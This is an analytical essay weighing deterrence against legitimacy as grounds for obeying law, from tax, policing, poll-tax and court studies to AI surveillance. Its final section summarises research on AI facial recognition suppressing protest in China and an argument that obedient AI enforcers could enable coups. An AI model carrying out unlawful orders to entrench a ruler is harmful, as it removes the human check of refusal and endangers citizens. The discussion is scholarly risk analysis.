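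These are differences in what people said they would do, and most of the participants were white Americans. Because every participant read about a punishment, the experiments also cannot show whether punishing a popular act lowers willingness or punishing an unpopular one raises it. If the second effect is large, a police force could gain goodwill by punishing what the public condemns.

The researchers attribute the effect to legitimacy, because participants who thought the police less legitimate were also less willing to comply. In their third experiment, which gives some reason to doubt this, they described the police either as respected for fairness and transparency or as often criticised for corruption and bias. The good reputation raised perceived legitimacy by 0.62 points. In the same data, each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to comply. If legitimacy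 were the cause, the good reputation should therefore have raised willingness by roughly 0.3 points, but it made no detectable difference. Perhaps anger at John's punishment lowered both legitimacy and willingness, which would be closer to Sherman's theory than to Tyler's.

A penalty can also seem unjust because of whom it falls on. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, tested fining a whole group when one member failed to contribute to a common fund. Overall, the fines did not increase cooperation, and most participants thought them unfair.

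### Penalties that people choose

People who resent penalties imposed by others might respond better to penalties they have chosen. Tyran and Feld (2002) tested this with 102 students in Switzerland in *Why People Obey the Law*, a paper with the same title as Tyler's book. Each player in a group of three had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund, and every point in the fund gave each member half a point. As with taxes, each player gained by free riding. Keeping the 20 points always left a player 10 points better off than contributing them, although everyone did better if all three contributed than if none did.

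The "law" required players to contribute everything, and those who contributed less paid a fine. A fine of 14 points was enough to make a selfish player obey, but a fine of 4 was not. The experimenters imposed the fine in some groups, while other groups voted on it.

| Fine for not contributing in full | Average contribution when imposed | Average contribution when accepted by vote |
|---|---|---|
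| 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% |

With no fine and no vote, players contributed 30%. Imposing the mild fine thus did not reduce goodwill, but it barely raised contributions. The same fine raised them much more when players had voted for it, and the severe fine was effective whether or not they had voted for it.

In Tyran and Feld's experiment, contributions depended more on whether a mild fine passed than on who had voted for it. They asked every player in advance what he or she would do under each possible result. Those who voted for the fine contributed 62% if it passed and 17% if it failed, while those who voted against it contributed 68% and 23%. This counts against the objection that cooperative people vote for fines and would have contributed anyway.

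Players seem to have treated a vote for the fine as a promise. They expected the other two to contribute about 25% if neither had supported it and about 95% if both had, and they contributed more when they expected more from others. This is close to Levi's conditional taxpayer, except that the vote, rather than the threat of punishment, assured players that others would contribute. A referendum can therefore backfire. Groups that rejected the mild fine contributed only 22%.

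The comparison between voted and imposed mild fines is based on small groups and only just reached statistical significance. In at least one later experiment, voting had no clear effect on how well a mild fine worked. Voting may also fail where people need penalties most. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted participants into groups by how cooperative they were. Even the uncooperative groups generally obeyed rules backed by heavy punishments that nobody could vote to change, but when these groups could vote on the rules, they failed to develop a system that worked.

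People can also choose the enforcer instead of the penalty. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, ran a similar game with 1,541 farmers from 50 communities in Uganda. Leaders with the power to punish increased contributions, and did so more when the farmers had elected them than when a lottery had chosen them. Farmers who deferred to authority in the game also cooperated more in their own farming organisations, so the result probably reflects more than the artificial setting. However, an election lets people choose someone competent as well as express consent, so elected leaders may have punished more sensibly.

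The effect of punishment also depends on the enforcer's interests. *Punishment*, a 2019 research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing. People can easily mistake a fine for extortion when the person who imposes it profits from it.

Explaining what punishment is for may help preserve willing obedience. *Punish and Voice* compared groups whose members could punish one another, send messages about how people ought to behave, or do both. In the later rounds, average contributions were 10.7 with punishment alone, 9.9 with messages alone and 14.5 with both, although the differences were only marginally significant. When the experimenters removed both options, contributions fell to 3.8 in the groups that had used punishment alone and to 9.1 in those that had used both.

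### Persuasion first

A penalty is most likely to weaken willingness if it is small enough that people will pay it for convenience, if officials leave people unsure whether the rule binds them, or if it punishes conduct that people think harmless or right. It is more likely to support willingness if people helped to choose it, if the enforcer does not profit from it, and if people see it as a way to deal with others who refuse to do their share. These conditions come mostly from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so governments should not treat them as settled. They also matter less when a penalty is severe and certain, since the students in Switzerland complied under a heavy fine whoever had chosen it. Most laws have milder or less certain penalties, so they depend more on goodwill.

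Responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book, is meant to keep goodwill while holding penalties in reserve. Regulators start with education and persuasion, and move on to warnings, fines and prosecution only if a person keeps refusing to comply. They ease off if she begins to cooperate. The approach is usually drawn as a pyramid because regulators should be able to deal with most people at the bottom. Regulators don't have to guess people's motives in advance. Someone who made an honest mistake corrects it after a conversation and never faces a threat, while someone who exploits the regulator's patience is soon penalized. The Asnières scheme similarly excused a family's first short delay, fined later ones and kept exclusion as a last resort.

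The Australian Taxation Office adopted a version of responsive regulation called the Compliance Model in 1998, when it needed the public's cooperation to introduce a new sales tax. Valerie Braithwaite writes in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) that Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia and others later adapted the model. She stresses that it requires more than politeness. Officials have to listen to objections, explain their disapproval and consider a taxpayer's efforts to put things right when they decide on a punishment.

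Officials found this difficult. In one case Braithwaite describes, tax officers visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check their registration details and build a cooperative relationship. The dealers did not believe this, because the government already had the details. The officers were unsure whether they should also look for signs of evasion, and some visits led to enforcement action. People who are investigated after a seemingly friendly visit could easily come to distrust the next one.

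None of the studies that Braithwaite introduces compares how much people paid under the model with how much they would have paid under ordinary enforcement. They are evidence about how hard responsive regulation is to put into practice, but they leave open whether it raises compliance. A good test would randomly assign some taxpayers to persuasion first and others to immediate penalties, then follow both groups for several years.

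The pyramid also assumes that people broadly accept the rule at its base. The tax lawyer David Duff points out in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* that many citizens dispute particular taxes, and that tax law is often so unclear that a company and the tax office can honestly disagree about what it requires. If the office responds with increasingly heavy penalties before a court has ruled, it may be punishing people for reading the law correctly. Duff suggests that legislators add statements of principle to their detailed rules, so that taxpayers can see what a rule is for before anyone punishes them for breaking it.

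## Which kind of control costs less and lasts longer

Supporters of fair treatment claim that willing obedience costs less than fear and lasts longer. The two claims need separate tests, because a cheap form of control may not outlast an expensive one.

### What a threat costs

A government that relies on fear has to pay for enough surveillance that people expect the police to catch them, and then for arrests, trials and prisons. Tyler argues that these costs never end, because fear does not create a sense of duty. People who obey out of duty need less watching, so he concludes that legitimacy costs less, much as Levi does when she discusses transaction costs. He also thinks that police forces often spend their money badly. Large American forces had officers spend much of their time stopping and searching people on the street, although only about 6% of people even in high-crime areas are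 involved in violence.

Waste of this kind is a reason to improve deterrence, not necessarily to replace it, and Tyler himself says that targeted policing works better and costs much less. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013) cite two estimates in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*. The first is that California's "three strikes" law deterred 31,000 crimes a year and cost about $4.6 billion in imprisonment, or roughly $150,000 per crime. The second is that the same money spent on hiring police could prevent about a million crimes, or $4,600 per crime. The second estimate is a projection, and a large police force might get less from each new officer than a small one. But if it is even roughly right, one deterrent policy costs about 30 times as much per crime prevented as the other, and legitimacy could easily be cheaper than the first and more expensive than the second.

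A deeper problem with Tyler's argument is that a threat costs most when it fails. Mark Kleiman (2009) points out in *When Brute Force Fails* that enforcement agencies can deal with only so many offenders at once, so each person's risk depends on how many others are offending. Suppose 100 people can each gain 10 by breaking a rule, the fine is 50, and the inspectors can catch five people.

| People who offend | Chance that inspectors catch each one | Expected fine | Does offending pay? |
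|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | Yes |
| 25 | 20% | 10 | Breaks even |
| 10 | 50% | 25 | No |
| 5 | 100% | 50 | No |

If all 100 offend, each expects to pay only 2.5 for a gain of 10, so they keep offending. If only ten offend, each expects to pay 25, so they stop. Offending spreads when there are more than 25 offenders and dies out when there are fewer, even though the inspectors and the fine are the same. The lawless town ends up with 100 offences and five punishments in every period, while the law-abiding town has none. More crime and more punishment can therefore go together, and a government that punishes many people may wrongly conclude that deterrence is inherently expensive.

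A lawless town can become law-abiding if its inspectors can temporarily catch 21 people instead of five. The expected fine is then 10.5 even if everyone offends, so nobody has a reason to offend. Once people have stopped, five inspections are enough again. Kleiman compares this to a riot, which takes far more police to suppress than the same streets need the next day.

He also thinks that a government can often manage without the extra capacity. His blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman 2009) describes two men, Al and Bob, who each save $10 by breaking a rule that carries a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each faces a one-in-two chance of the penalty, an expected loss of $7.50, so both break it. But if the authorities announce that they will always punish Al first, Al has to comply, which leaves Bob as the only possible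 offender, so he has to comply too. The inspectors in the town of 100 could likewise announce that they would punish offenders in alphabetical order. The first five people on the list would obey because they would be certain to be punished if they didn't. The next five would then be in the same position, and so on down to the hundredth, so nobody would pay a fine.

Punishing offenders in order of surname works only if everyone knows the order, believes it and expects the others to work out the consequences. The inspectors also have to know who has offended, which is often the hardest part of enforcement. Choosing whom to punish by surname is also far from neutral. Real programmes instead start with the most dangerous people or places, as Boston's Operation Ceasefire did with violent gangs, and the public may well consider that fair.

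A threat costs money even if nobody tests it. The inspectors in the law-abiding town still draw their salaries, and if the council dismisses them, people will eventually find out. A successful threat saves money on courts and prisons, but much less on surveillance, unless machines can do it more cheaply. Tyler is therefore right that the spending has to continue, though it can be lower than what is needed to bring a lawless town under control.

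Kleiman's best-known example is HOPE, a probation programme from Hawaii. People on probation took frequent random drug tests, and a failed test or missed appointment led quickly to a few days in jail, instead of the usual mix of ignored violations and occasional long sentences. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional Probation* (2018) describes a randomised trial of the same model with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In the programme, 30% missed an appointment with their probation officer, compared with 44% of people on ordinary probation, and 11% failed to pay their fees and fines, compared with 18%. But there was no real difference in new arrests (40% and 44%) or new convictions (28% and 26%). Participants also cost the criminal justice system more over two years than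 people on ordinary probation, partly because they spent more time locked up.

Swift punishment in the trial seems to have made people more obedient where officers were checking on them, but no less likely to commit crimes elsewhere. This is disappointing for Kleiman, since an earlier evaluation in Hawaii was more favourable. It suggests that the savings are much harder to achieve than his arithmetic implies. It doesn't refute the arithmetic, because the trial didn't try to move a whole population from one level of offending to another.

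### What willing obedience costs

Building legitimacy takes money and restraint. Tyler acknowledges that authorities who want it have to behave in ways the community thinks fair, and that police chiefs, who often believe they know best how to police, see sharing decisions with the public as a burden. If people also judge a government by its services and promises, as Levi thinks, it has to do much more. It has to provide the schools and roads it taxed people for, and courts that are quick and cheap enough for ordinary people to use. It also has to hold back when it could take more, and keep bargains that have become inconvenient. These are large sacrifices, even though they appear in no budget.

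The studies of fair policing show that it takes officers' time. In the three-city trial, departments lost 560 hours of patrol to train 14 officers before the experiment began. At the Australian checkpoints, officers who followed the longer script could presumably test fewer drivers per hour. These losses are modest, but they would be noticeable in a department that trained thousands of officers.

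The cost of gaining compliance through public services is hard to measure because the services have other purposes. A clinic may make residents more willing to pay their taxes, but its main purpose is to treat patients. Counting its whole cost as spending on compliance would make legitimacy look far too expensive, while counting none of it would make legitimacy look free. Police patrols raise the same problem, since the officers who deter burglars also help lost children and attend road accidents. A fair comparison would take what each method adds to government spending and subtract the value of its other benefits.

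A cost comparison would also have to count the violations that remain. Kleiman thinks the aim should be to minimise the combined harm from crime and crime control. When he wrote, the United States spent about $200 billion a year on catching and punishing criminals, while some estimates put the damage from crime as high as $1.4 trillion. On those figures, a method that cut the enforcement budget by a tenth but allowed crime to rise by 2% would save about $20 billion and add about $28 billion in damage.

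Governments have compared the two approaches most directly in letters to taxpayers. Letters that appeal to duty cost as much to post as letters that mention audits, and the threats raised compliance more. Antinyan and Asatryan cite trials in Britain and Norway that reported £9 million and $25 million in extra revenue from letters with almost no direct cost, although they also cite researchers who argue that such calculations ignore the costs to recipients. Postage is a small part of what either message costs. Threats are credible because the tax office pays auditors, and appeals to duty, where they work, persuade people because the government has behaved decently for years.

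No study appears to compare the total cost of deterrence (patrols, trials and prisons) with that of legitimacy (services, courts and restraint). The three-city trial comes closest to identifying a saving, because the trained officers made fewer arrests, which means less work for courts and jails. But the training did not raise perceived legitimacy, so even if other cities could repeat the saving, it would come from officers' restraint and not from a stronger sense of duty among the public. The belief that legitimacy is cheaper therefore rests on plausible reasoning rather than measurement.

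The comparison may also be slightly misconceived, because each kind of control can make the other cheaper. Suppose that 80 people in the town of 100 would obey out of duty whatever the inspectors did, and only 20 are open to temptation. Even if all 20 offended, each would expect a fine of 12.5, so the threat of five inspections deters them. Now suppose the council does something that destroys the sense of duty of ten of the 80. If all 30 people now open to temptation offend, the expected fine falls to about 8.3, which is less than each gains by offending. Losing the goodwill of ten people may therefore leave the council with 30 offenders, and to be sure of deterring them it would have to be able to catch seven people instead of five. Goodwill is worth a good deal to this council, but mainly because inspectors can deter everyone else.

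### The poll tax

In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government in effect tested what happens when a tax destroys goodwill. For centuries the local tax in England and Wales had depended on the value of people's property. The government replaced it with a poll tax, which charged almost every adult in a council area the same amount, whatever their income or the size of their house. Students and the unemployed paid a fifth of that amount. Many people thought the tax unfair, riots broke out, and large numbers refused to pay. In 1993 the government went back to taxing property.

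In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019) followed all 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. They measured evasion as the share of tax due that each council failed to collect.

| Years | Local tax | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–89 | Property tax | 2.8% |
| 1990–92 | Poll tax | 10–15% |
| 1993–94 | New property tax | 6.3% |

Evasion kept falling slowly after 1994 and took about ten years to return to its 1980s level. The increase had varied widely between councils, so Besley and colleagues studied the recovery by comparing councils with above-median and below-median evasion of the poll tax. The two groups had looked alike throughout the 1980s, but after the poll tax ended, evasion stayed higher in the councils where it had risen most. The gap shrank each year but remained statistically significant until 2002, even after the researchers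 controlled for differences in income, renting, house values and local politics.

Deterrence theory doesn't easily explain why people would go on evading a tax because of one that no longer existed. Besley and colleagues explain it with a model in which a person evades when:

tax owed > expected penalty + cost to conscience + loss of reputation

The last term depends on what other people do. Where 3% of people evade, neighbours who hear about an evader will think him unusually selfish, but where 13% do, the evaders include many fairly ordinary people, so he has less to be ashamed of. Honest payers also gain less where evasion is common, because much evasion goes unseen and an apparently clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty. So as long as evaders are a minority, as they were in every council in every year, evasion becomes more tempting as it spreads.

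People learn only after a delay how many others have evaded, so this year's evasion depends partly on last year's. If the poll tax reduces people's willingness to pay and its repeal restores it, evasion follows a simple path:

evasion after *t* years = normal evasion + initial jump × λ^t

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly people respond to one another. If reputation did not matter, λ would be 0 and evasion would return to normal in the first year after repeal. The next table uses an invented λ of 0.7 for two imaginary councils, each with normal evasion of 3%.

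| Years after the poll tax | Council where evasion jumped to 13% | Council where evasion jumped to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.1% |

Both councils lose 30% of their excess evasion each year, but the first starts with more, so it takes longer to fall to any given level. In the real data, too, the councils with the worst evasion took longest to recover.

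Besley and colleagues tested several other explanations. Councils run by the Labour Party, which opposed the poll tax, may have been reluctant to enforce it at first and gradually become stricter. But allowing for Labour control made little difference to the results. The councils with high evasion may also have had poor tax offices that improved with practice. In that case, evasion of local business taxes, which the same councils collected, should have followed a similar path, but it did not.

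Some people may have dropped off official records to avoid the poll tax, and a council might have needed years to find them again, so the recovery could have been slow even if norms had not changed. The business comparison does not rule this out, because a shop can't hide so easily. The measure also counts all uncollected tax as evasion, including tax owed by people who could not afford it. The researchers had no direct evidence of anyone's motives, so their explanation is still an inference, though it is the most convincing one available.

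They estimate that the episode cost about £5 billion in 2009 prices, around a quarter of a year's local tax. Half of the loss came after the poll tax was abolished. This is one of the few estimates of the cost of losing public goodwill, and it is large for a policy that lasted three years.

Losing goodwill seems to make threats less effective too. Single-party councils enforced taxes much more forcefully than coalitions did, so Besley, Jensen and Persson (2015), in *Norms of tax compliance*, compared councils where one party had a narrow majority with councils where it had just missed one. The same increase in enforcement reduced evasion more in places where few people had evaded the poll tax. We would expect this from Kleiman's arithmetic even without a change in norms, since a tax office with fewer evaders to pursue can catch a larger share of them.

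The poll tax is good evidence that willingness to comply, once lost, can take a decade to return, but not that legitimacy endures. Compliance stayed at about 97% throughout the 1980s, then fell by around ten percentage points almost as soon as the government introduced a tax that people thought unfair. The great majority kept paying, but some of them must have done so out of fear. If Besley and colleagues are right, the effect that persisted afterwards was an expectation about other taxpayers, which is closer to Levi's theory than to Tyler's. People's main complaint was also about who paid how much, so a more courteous way of collecting the same tax would probably not have satisfied them.

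### How long fear lasts

The effects of a police crackdown usually last a much shorter time. Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or in the threat of arrest. Offending fell at first in 15 of them, but in most of the longer crackdowns the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the extra police were still there. Sherman calls this fading "initial deterrence decay", as Sorg and colleagues explain. The drunk-driving crackdown that Ross described is an example of it.

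Residual deterrence, the effect that remains after the police have left, also decays. In one experiment, raids on crack houses reduced calls to the police, but the effect had gone within two weeks. In five of Sherman's cases, however, deterrence continued well after the crackdown, and in two of those it lasted longer than the crackdown had. People don't know exactly when the police have stopped looking, so a threat can keep working for a while at no cost. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from place to place. The police would leave each place before offenders had learned the real risk, and then benefit while offenders still feared them.

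Two experiments suggest how long deterrence lasts after a patrol leaves. In Philadelphia in the summer of 2009, 240 new officers patrolled 60 violent areas on foot, and violent crime fell by 23% compared with similar areas. The 22-week patrols lost their effect before they ended, but the 12-week patrols did not, which fits Sherman's advice. Sorg and colleagues found no lasting benefit in either group after the experiment. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues randomly reassigned police patrols among 15 hot spots every day for 248 days. They concluded that police could best exploit residual deterrence by staying away for four days after a patrol. On this evidence, a force does not have to patrol every street every day, but it does have to return within the week.

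These four days and the ten years after the poll tax aren't comparable, so they don't show that legitimacy lasts far longer than fear. The patrol studies measure how long a policy's benefit lasts after the policy ends, while the poll tax study measures how long the damage lasts. A proper comparison would need evidence on how long the benefit of fair treatment lasts after that treatment stops, and there is hardly any. The three-city trial did follow crime after the trained officers' patrols ended, but found no statistically significant benefit.

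Fear can also last longer than it does on a patrolled street. The self-employed Americans whom auditors caught underpaying were still declaring much more income three years later. An audit is personal and unpleasant, and the taxpayer learns from it that auditors can find what he hides, which remains true afterward. A burglar who sees a patrol car learns only where the police are that evening. How long a threat lasts probably depends less on whether it works through fear than on whether people have a reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

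### A reservoir of support

The political scientist David Easton gave a reason to expect legitimacy to last. He distinguished specific support, which is approval of what leaders are currently doing, from diffuse support, which is attachment to an institution and its principles. He described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill. It builds up over many years, often from childhood, and lets an institution survive decisions people dislike. A government with such support could raise an unpopular tax without losing obedience, provided it did not do so too often.

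The United States Supreme Court seemed for a long time to be a good example, because its unpopular rulings had done little harm to its standing. In June 2022 it ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, compared surveys from before and after the decision. Each survey included three questions about support for the Court as an institution, and the table shows the share of people who gave no supportive answers.

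| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

A single decision had removed a good part of the institution's legitimacy. The slight improvement between the last two surveys was not statistically significant, so most of the damage had lasted for at least seven months.

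Gibson tests a theory that people who value democracy and the rule of law tend to support the courts again once the memory of an unpopular ruling fades. In 2023, belief in the rule of law was the strongest predictor of support for the Supreme Court, and people's opinion of *Dobbs* mattered much less than it had the year before. Gibson thinks this may be a sign of recovery. But each survey sampled different people, so the results cannot show whether anyone who had turned against the Court was coming back. The surveys also measured support, not obedience, and people who have lost all respect for the Court may still obey the law.

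*Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* tested the idea of a reservoir by studying the same people in West Germany in 1974 and again in 1976. If people acquire their support for a political system early in life, it should resist change when they are adults. The study found no evidence that it did. People's attitudes to the system changed with their satisfaction with its performance. Two years is a short time, and West Germany was a young democracy whose older citizens had grown up under a dictatorship. Still, neither case supports the view that legitimacy, once established, needs little upkeep. Legitimacy, like a threat, seems to depend on people continuing to see grounds for it.

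### Occupations and dictatorships

Military occupation is the hardest case for the view that coercion costs more than it yields. Few people under occupation believe the occupying army has a right to rule them, yet Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concludes that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He examined Germany's occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe. He disagrees with the many scholars who have assumed that national feeling makes occupying modern industrial countries unprofitable, because the conqueror must spend so much suppressing resistance from people who do as little work for him as they can.

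If Liberman is right, an occupier can profit from ruling by fear even when he has almost no legitimacy. This may be because, by Kleiman's arithmetic, he needs relatively few soldiers to keep resistance rare once he has convinced people that it is rare and that he will punish it savagely. But his profit doesn't account for the suffering of the people he rules, and it doesn't show whether a government the population accepted could have raised more from the same economy while spending less.

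These cases provide less evidence about durability. The German occupations lasted about four years each and the Japanese empire a few decades, and all of them ended because the occupier lost a war. Without those defeats, they might have lasted much longer or soon become unaffordable. The Soviet Union's domination of Eastern Europe is more informative because it continued for over 40 years in peacetime. It lasted longer than many elected governments' constitutions, even though this form of control is supposed to be fragile.

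Long-lived repressive governments seldom depend on repression alone, though. They usually also give jobs and privileges to people whose support they need, and claim a right to rule in the name of the nation, a religion or the working class. Some of their subjects believe the claim. So if such a government lasts for 50 years, observers can't easily tell how much of its survival is due to the secret police. Looking only at the survivors is also misleading, because a government that tried to rule by fear and fell within a year would attract much less attention.

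Obedience may also conceal how close a government is to collapse. Suppose the offence in the town of 100 is now joining a protest. Everyone dislikes the government and would value the chance to protest at 10, the penalty is 50, and the police can arrest five people. Anyone who expects to protest alone faces certain arrest, so nobody protests. The police have nothing to do, and people say they support the government when asked, because honesty is dangerous. A visitor would reasonably describe the government as cheap to run, stable and popular. But if something convinces people that 30 others will turn out, the expected penalty drops to about 8, and all 100 have a reason to join. They have learned what the others think, but their own opinion of the government has not changed.

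This is one reason revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. In 1989 communist governments that had seemed secure for decades fell across Eastern Europe within a few months. Hidden opposition does not fully explain their fall, because the threat behind them had also weakened once the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send tanks to save them. Their fall still suggests that rule by fear may last a long time and then fail without warning, whereas a government whose citizens can complain openly has some chance of noticing that it is losing their support. It does not prove that legitimate governments are safer.

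Repression may create new enemies too. Tyler cites research finding that less repressive and more legitimate states suffer less terrorism, and he argues that threats do little to stop people moved by a sense of injustice. He concedes that research on whether weighing what they stand to lose deters terrorists is not well developed.

### The people who carry out the threats

The example of the town of 100 has so far assumed that the police obey orders. But arrests depend on willing officers, and no ruler can have every officer watched by another, because the watchers would need watching too. If two-fifths of the town's police refuse to act, the rest can arrest only three people, and protest becomes worthwhile once 15 people are likely to join, instead of 25. The public may also hear about the refusals, which would lead each person to expect more people to join. A fairly small loss of loyalty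 among the police can therefore do more to bring down a government than a large loss of support among people who were never going to protest.

Weber thought that a ruler could not safely rely on material interest alone to keep his staff loyal. One reason to agree with him is that an officer who serves only for money needs the ruler to keep paying and protecting him. Once he suspects that the ruler may fall, the ruler's promises lose their value, and he has to consider what the next government will do to people who fired on crowds. Pay is therefore least reliable in a crisis, when the ruler most needs obedience. Fear has a similar weakness, because an officer will stop fearing his superiors if he thinks his colleagues are about to desert.

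Believing that the ruler is entitled to command would keep an officer obedient for longer, as might shared ideology, ethnic loyalty or attachment to his unit. The ruler needs these motives in only a small part of the population, and he can select people who have them, promote the loyal and treat them well. This makes coercion more practical than it would be if the ruler had to frighten everyone, and may explain why so many unpopular governments last.

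Occupiers face the problem most acutely, since exploiting a conquered country is much cheaper if its own officials and police keep working. When the Germans arrested the Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply even though the German army was still in the country. Soldiers may be able to put down a revolt but not to replace the constables who know whom to question after a burglary. Even a ruler who wants only submission from the public needs some willing people to enforce it.

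## Automated enforcement and AI authorities

A ruler could manage with fewer willing people if machines did more of the watching and punishing. This raises two separate questions, whether coercion would take fewer resources and whether people would accept machines as fair authorities. AI systems also have to follow rules, and may do so for reasons that have little in common with fear or a sense of duty.

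### Whether machines make coercion cheaper

Chinese police forces have bought facial-recognition software on a large scale. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether this software helps prevent protest. They combined government purchasing records with news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They found that unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, led its security agencies to buy more of the software over the next three months.

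The effect of facial-recognition AI on unrest is hard to measure because places with more unrest tend to have more of the software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which influences whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the results probably don't just reflect modern, well-run local governments.

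The evidence is good but not conclusive. The basic estimate for AI was only marginally significant, and prefectures did not receive the software at random. The study also cannot separate deterrence from incapacitation, since police could use the software either to scare people away from a protest or to detain the organisers beforehand. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

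A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that the departments saved on wages, but the study does not compare the savings with the price of the software and cameras.

Better information might save a government much more than wages. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator who cannot tell his most determined opponents from the mild ones, because people hide their views when honesty is dangerous. He can keep the mild ones from acting against him by providing public services for everyone, a strategy political scientists call co-optation. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them instead, which Xu argues is cheaper.

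Suppose that five of the 100 people in the town from the previous section would organise a protest, and the other 95 would join one but never start one. If the police can arrest five people and choose them at random, they will miss all the organisers about three times in four. If they know who the organisers are, they can prevent the protest by arresting those five.

Xu tested his theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases and the tracking of identity cards and later added street cameras. The government introduced it in stages, so he could compare counties with and without a finished system. Security spending rose by 4% to 12% more in the counties that had one. In a later phase, counties with street cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, almost doubling the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew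 more slowly than elsewhere.

Xu estimates that the average county with a finished surveillance system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than it otherwise would have, and about 41 million less on welfare and agriculture. Any net saving therefore came from reduced services for residents, but the welfare estimate is so imprecise that there may have been none. The spending data also end only two years after the first systems were completed.

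The effect on arrests lasted at least four years, but by 2017 the counties with cameras were arresting no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. If they learned to hide, digital surveillance loses its effect much as a police patrol does, but more slowly.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI makes repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but doubts that rulers can use it to predict and prevent dissent on a large scale. It describes cycles in which a government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it, with China as the example. False alarms could cause such a cycle. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 who would organise a protest, and a system flags 90 of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about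 10,000 harmless people, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Investigating them all would waste police time and make enemies. But if the police adjust the system until it flags only 100 harmless people, it may find only 30 of the organisers.

Surveillance may also reduce goodwill toward a government. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study reactions to growing digital control in China. In their account, people weigh the risks of surveillance against its benefits, and their reaction depends on how intrusive it is and whether they know the state intends to use it to control them. If so, a government could limit this loss by presenting its cameras as protection against crime, for as long as people believed it.

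For some rulers, the greatest benefit of automation would be political. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a ruler's need for willing soldiers and officials. In the town of 100, police refusals lowered the number of people needed to make protest worthwhile from 25 to 15. If machines made the arrests and followed every order, the number would stay at 25 however much the police disliked the government. A ruler with hardly any human staff would largely avoid Weber's problem of keeping staff loyal.

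The Chinese evidence supports only a small part of this argument about what AI may make possible. The police there needed fewer patrol officers, but they still needed officers. A ruler with an automated force would also depend on the people who build, repair and direct the machines. They would be few enough for him to select carefully and pay well, but each would have far more power than a constable, and a handful might be able to disable the whole force. He would also have to be sure that the machines would obey him even when his orders broke the law.

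### Whether people accept machines as fair authorities

A speed camera does well on neutrality, one of Tyler's criteria, because it applies the same limit to every driver. It also never insults a driver or stops her because of her race. But it records the offence without giving her a chance to explain, and she may not learn of it until a letter arrives.

*The fast and the furious* (2005) reports that speed cameras met significant opposition in Britain and elsewhere, and that the authorities had to work hard to justify them. Opinion polls had counted supporters and opponents but had not examined the opponents' objections. The paper looks for ideas of unfairness and injustice behind those objections. Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, studied the cameras as a problem of procedural justice, from the point of view of British drivers the cameras had caught.

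A driver who has been fined has a reason to call the camera unfair. In *Getting around and getting on*, Wells (2015) reviews what she calls "self-interested resistance" to law enforcement technology, including speed cameras, security cameras and number-plate recognition. Complaints about fairness may therefore be partly about getting caught. The same applies to complaints about human officers, so comparing the two kinds of enforcement is more informative than counting complaints about one.

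*Camera or cop* compared police and camera enforcement of the ban on using a phone while driving. The drivers surveyed rated police enforcement as more procedurally just, particularly on listening, respect and politeness, though the differences were small to moderate. Drivers seem to have rated cameras lower for showing no courtesy, since a camera cannot be rude.

The survey measured opinions, so it does not show which kind of enforcement makes people put their phones away. A camera makes detection very likely for anyone who passes it, which could easily outweigh a small loss of perceived fairness. Tyler's theory predicts that the loss would matter on roads with no camera, where compliance depends more on duty. But scripted courtesy in the New Jersey traffic stops improved drivers' sense of obligation only slightly, so the effect on those roads may also be small.

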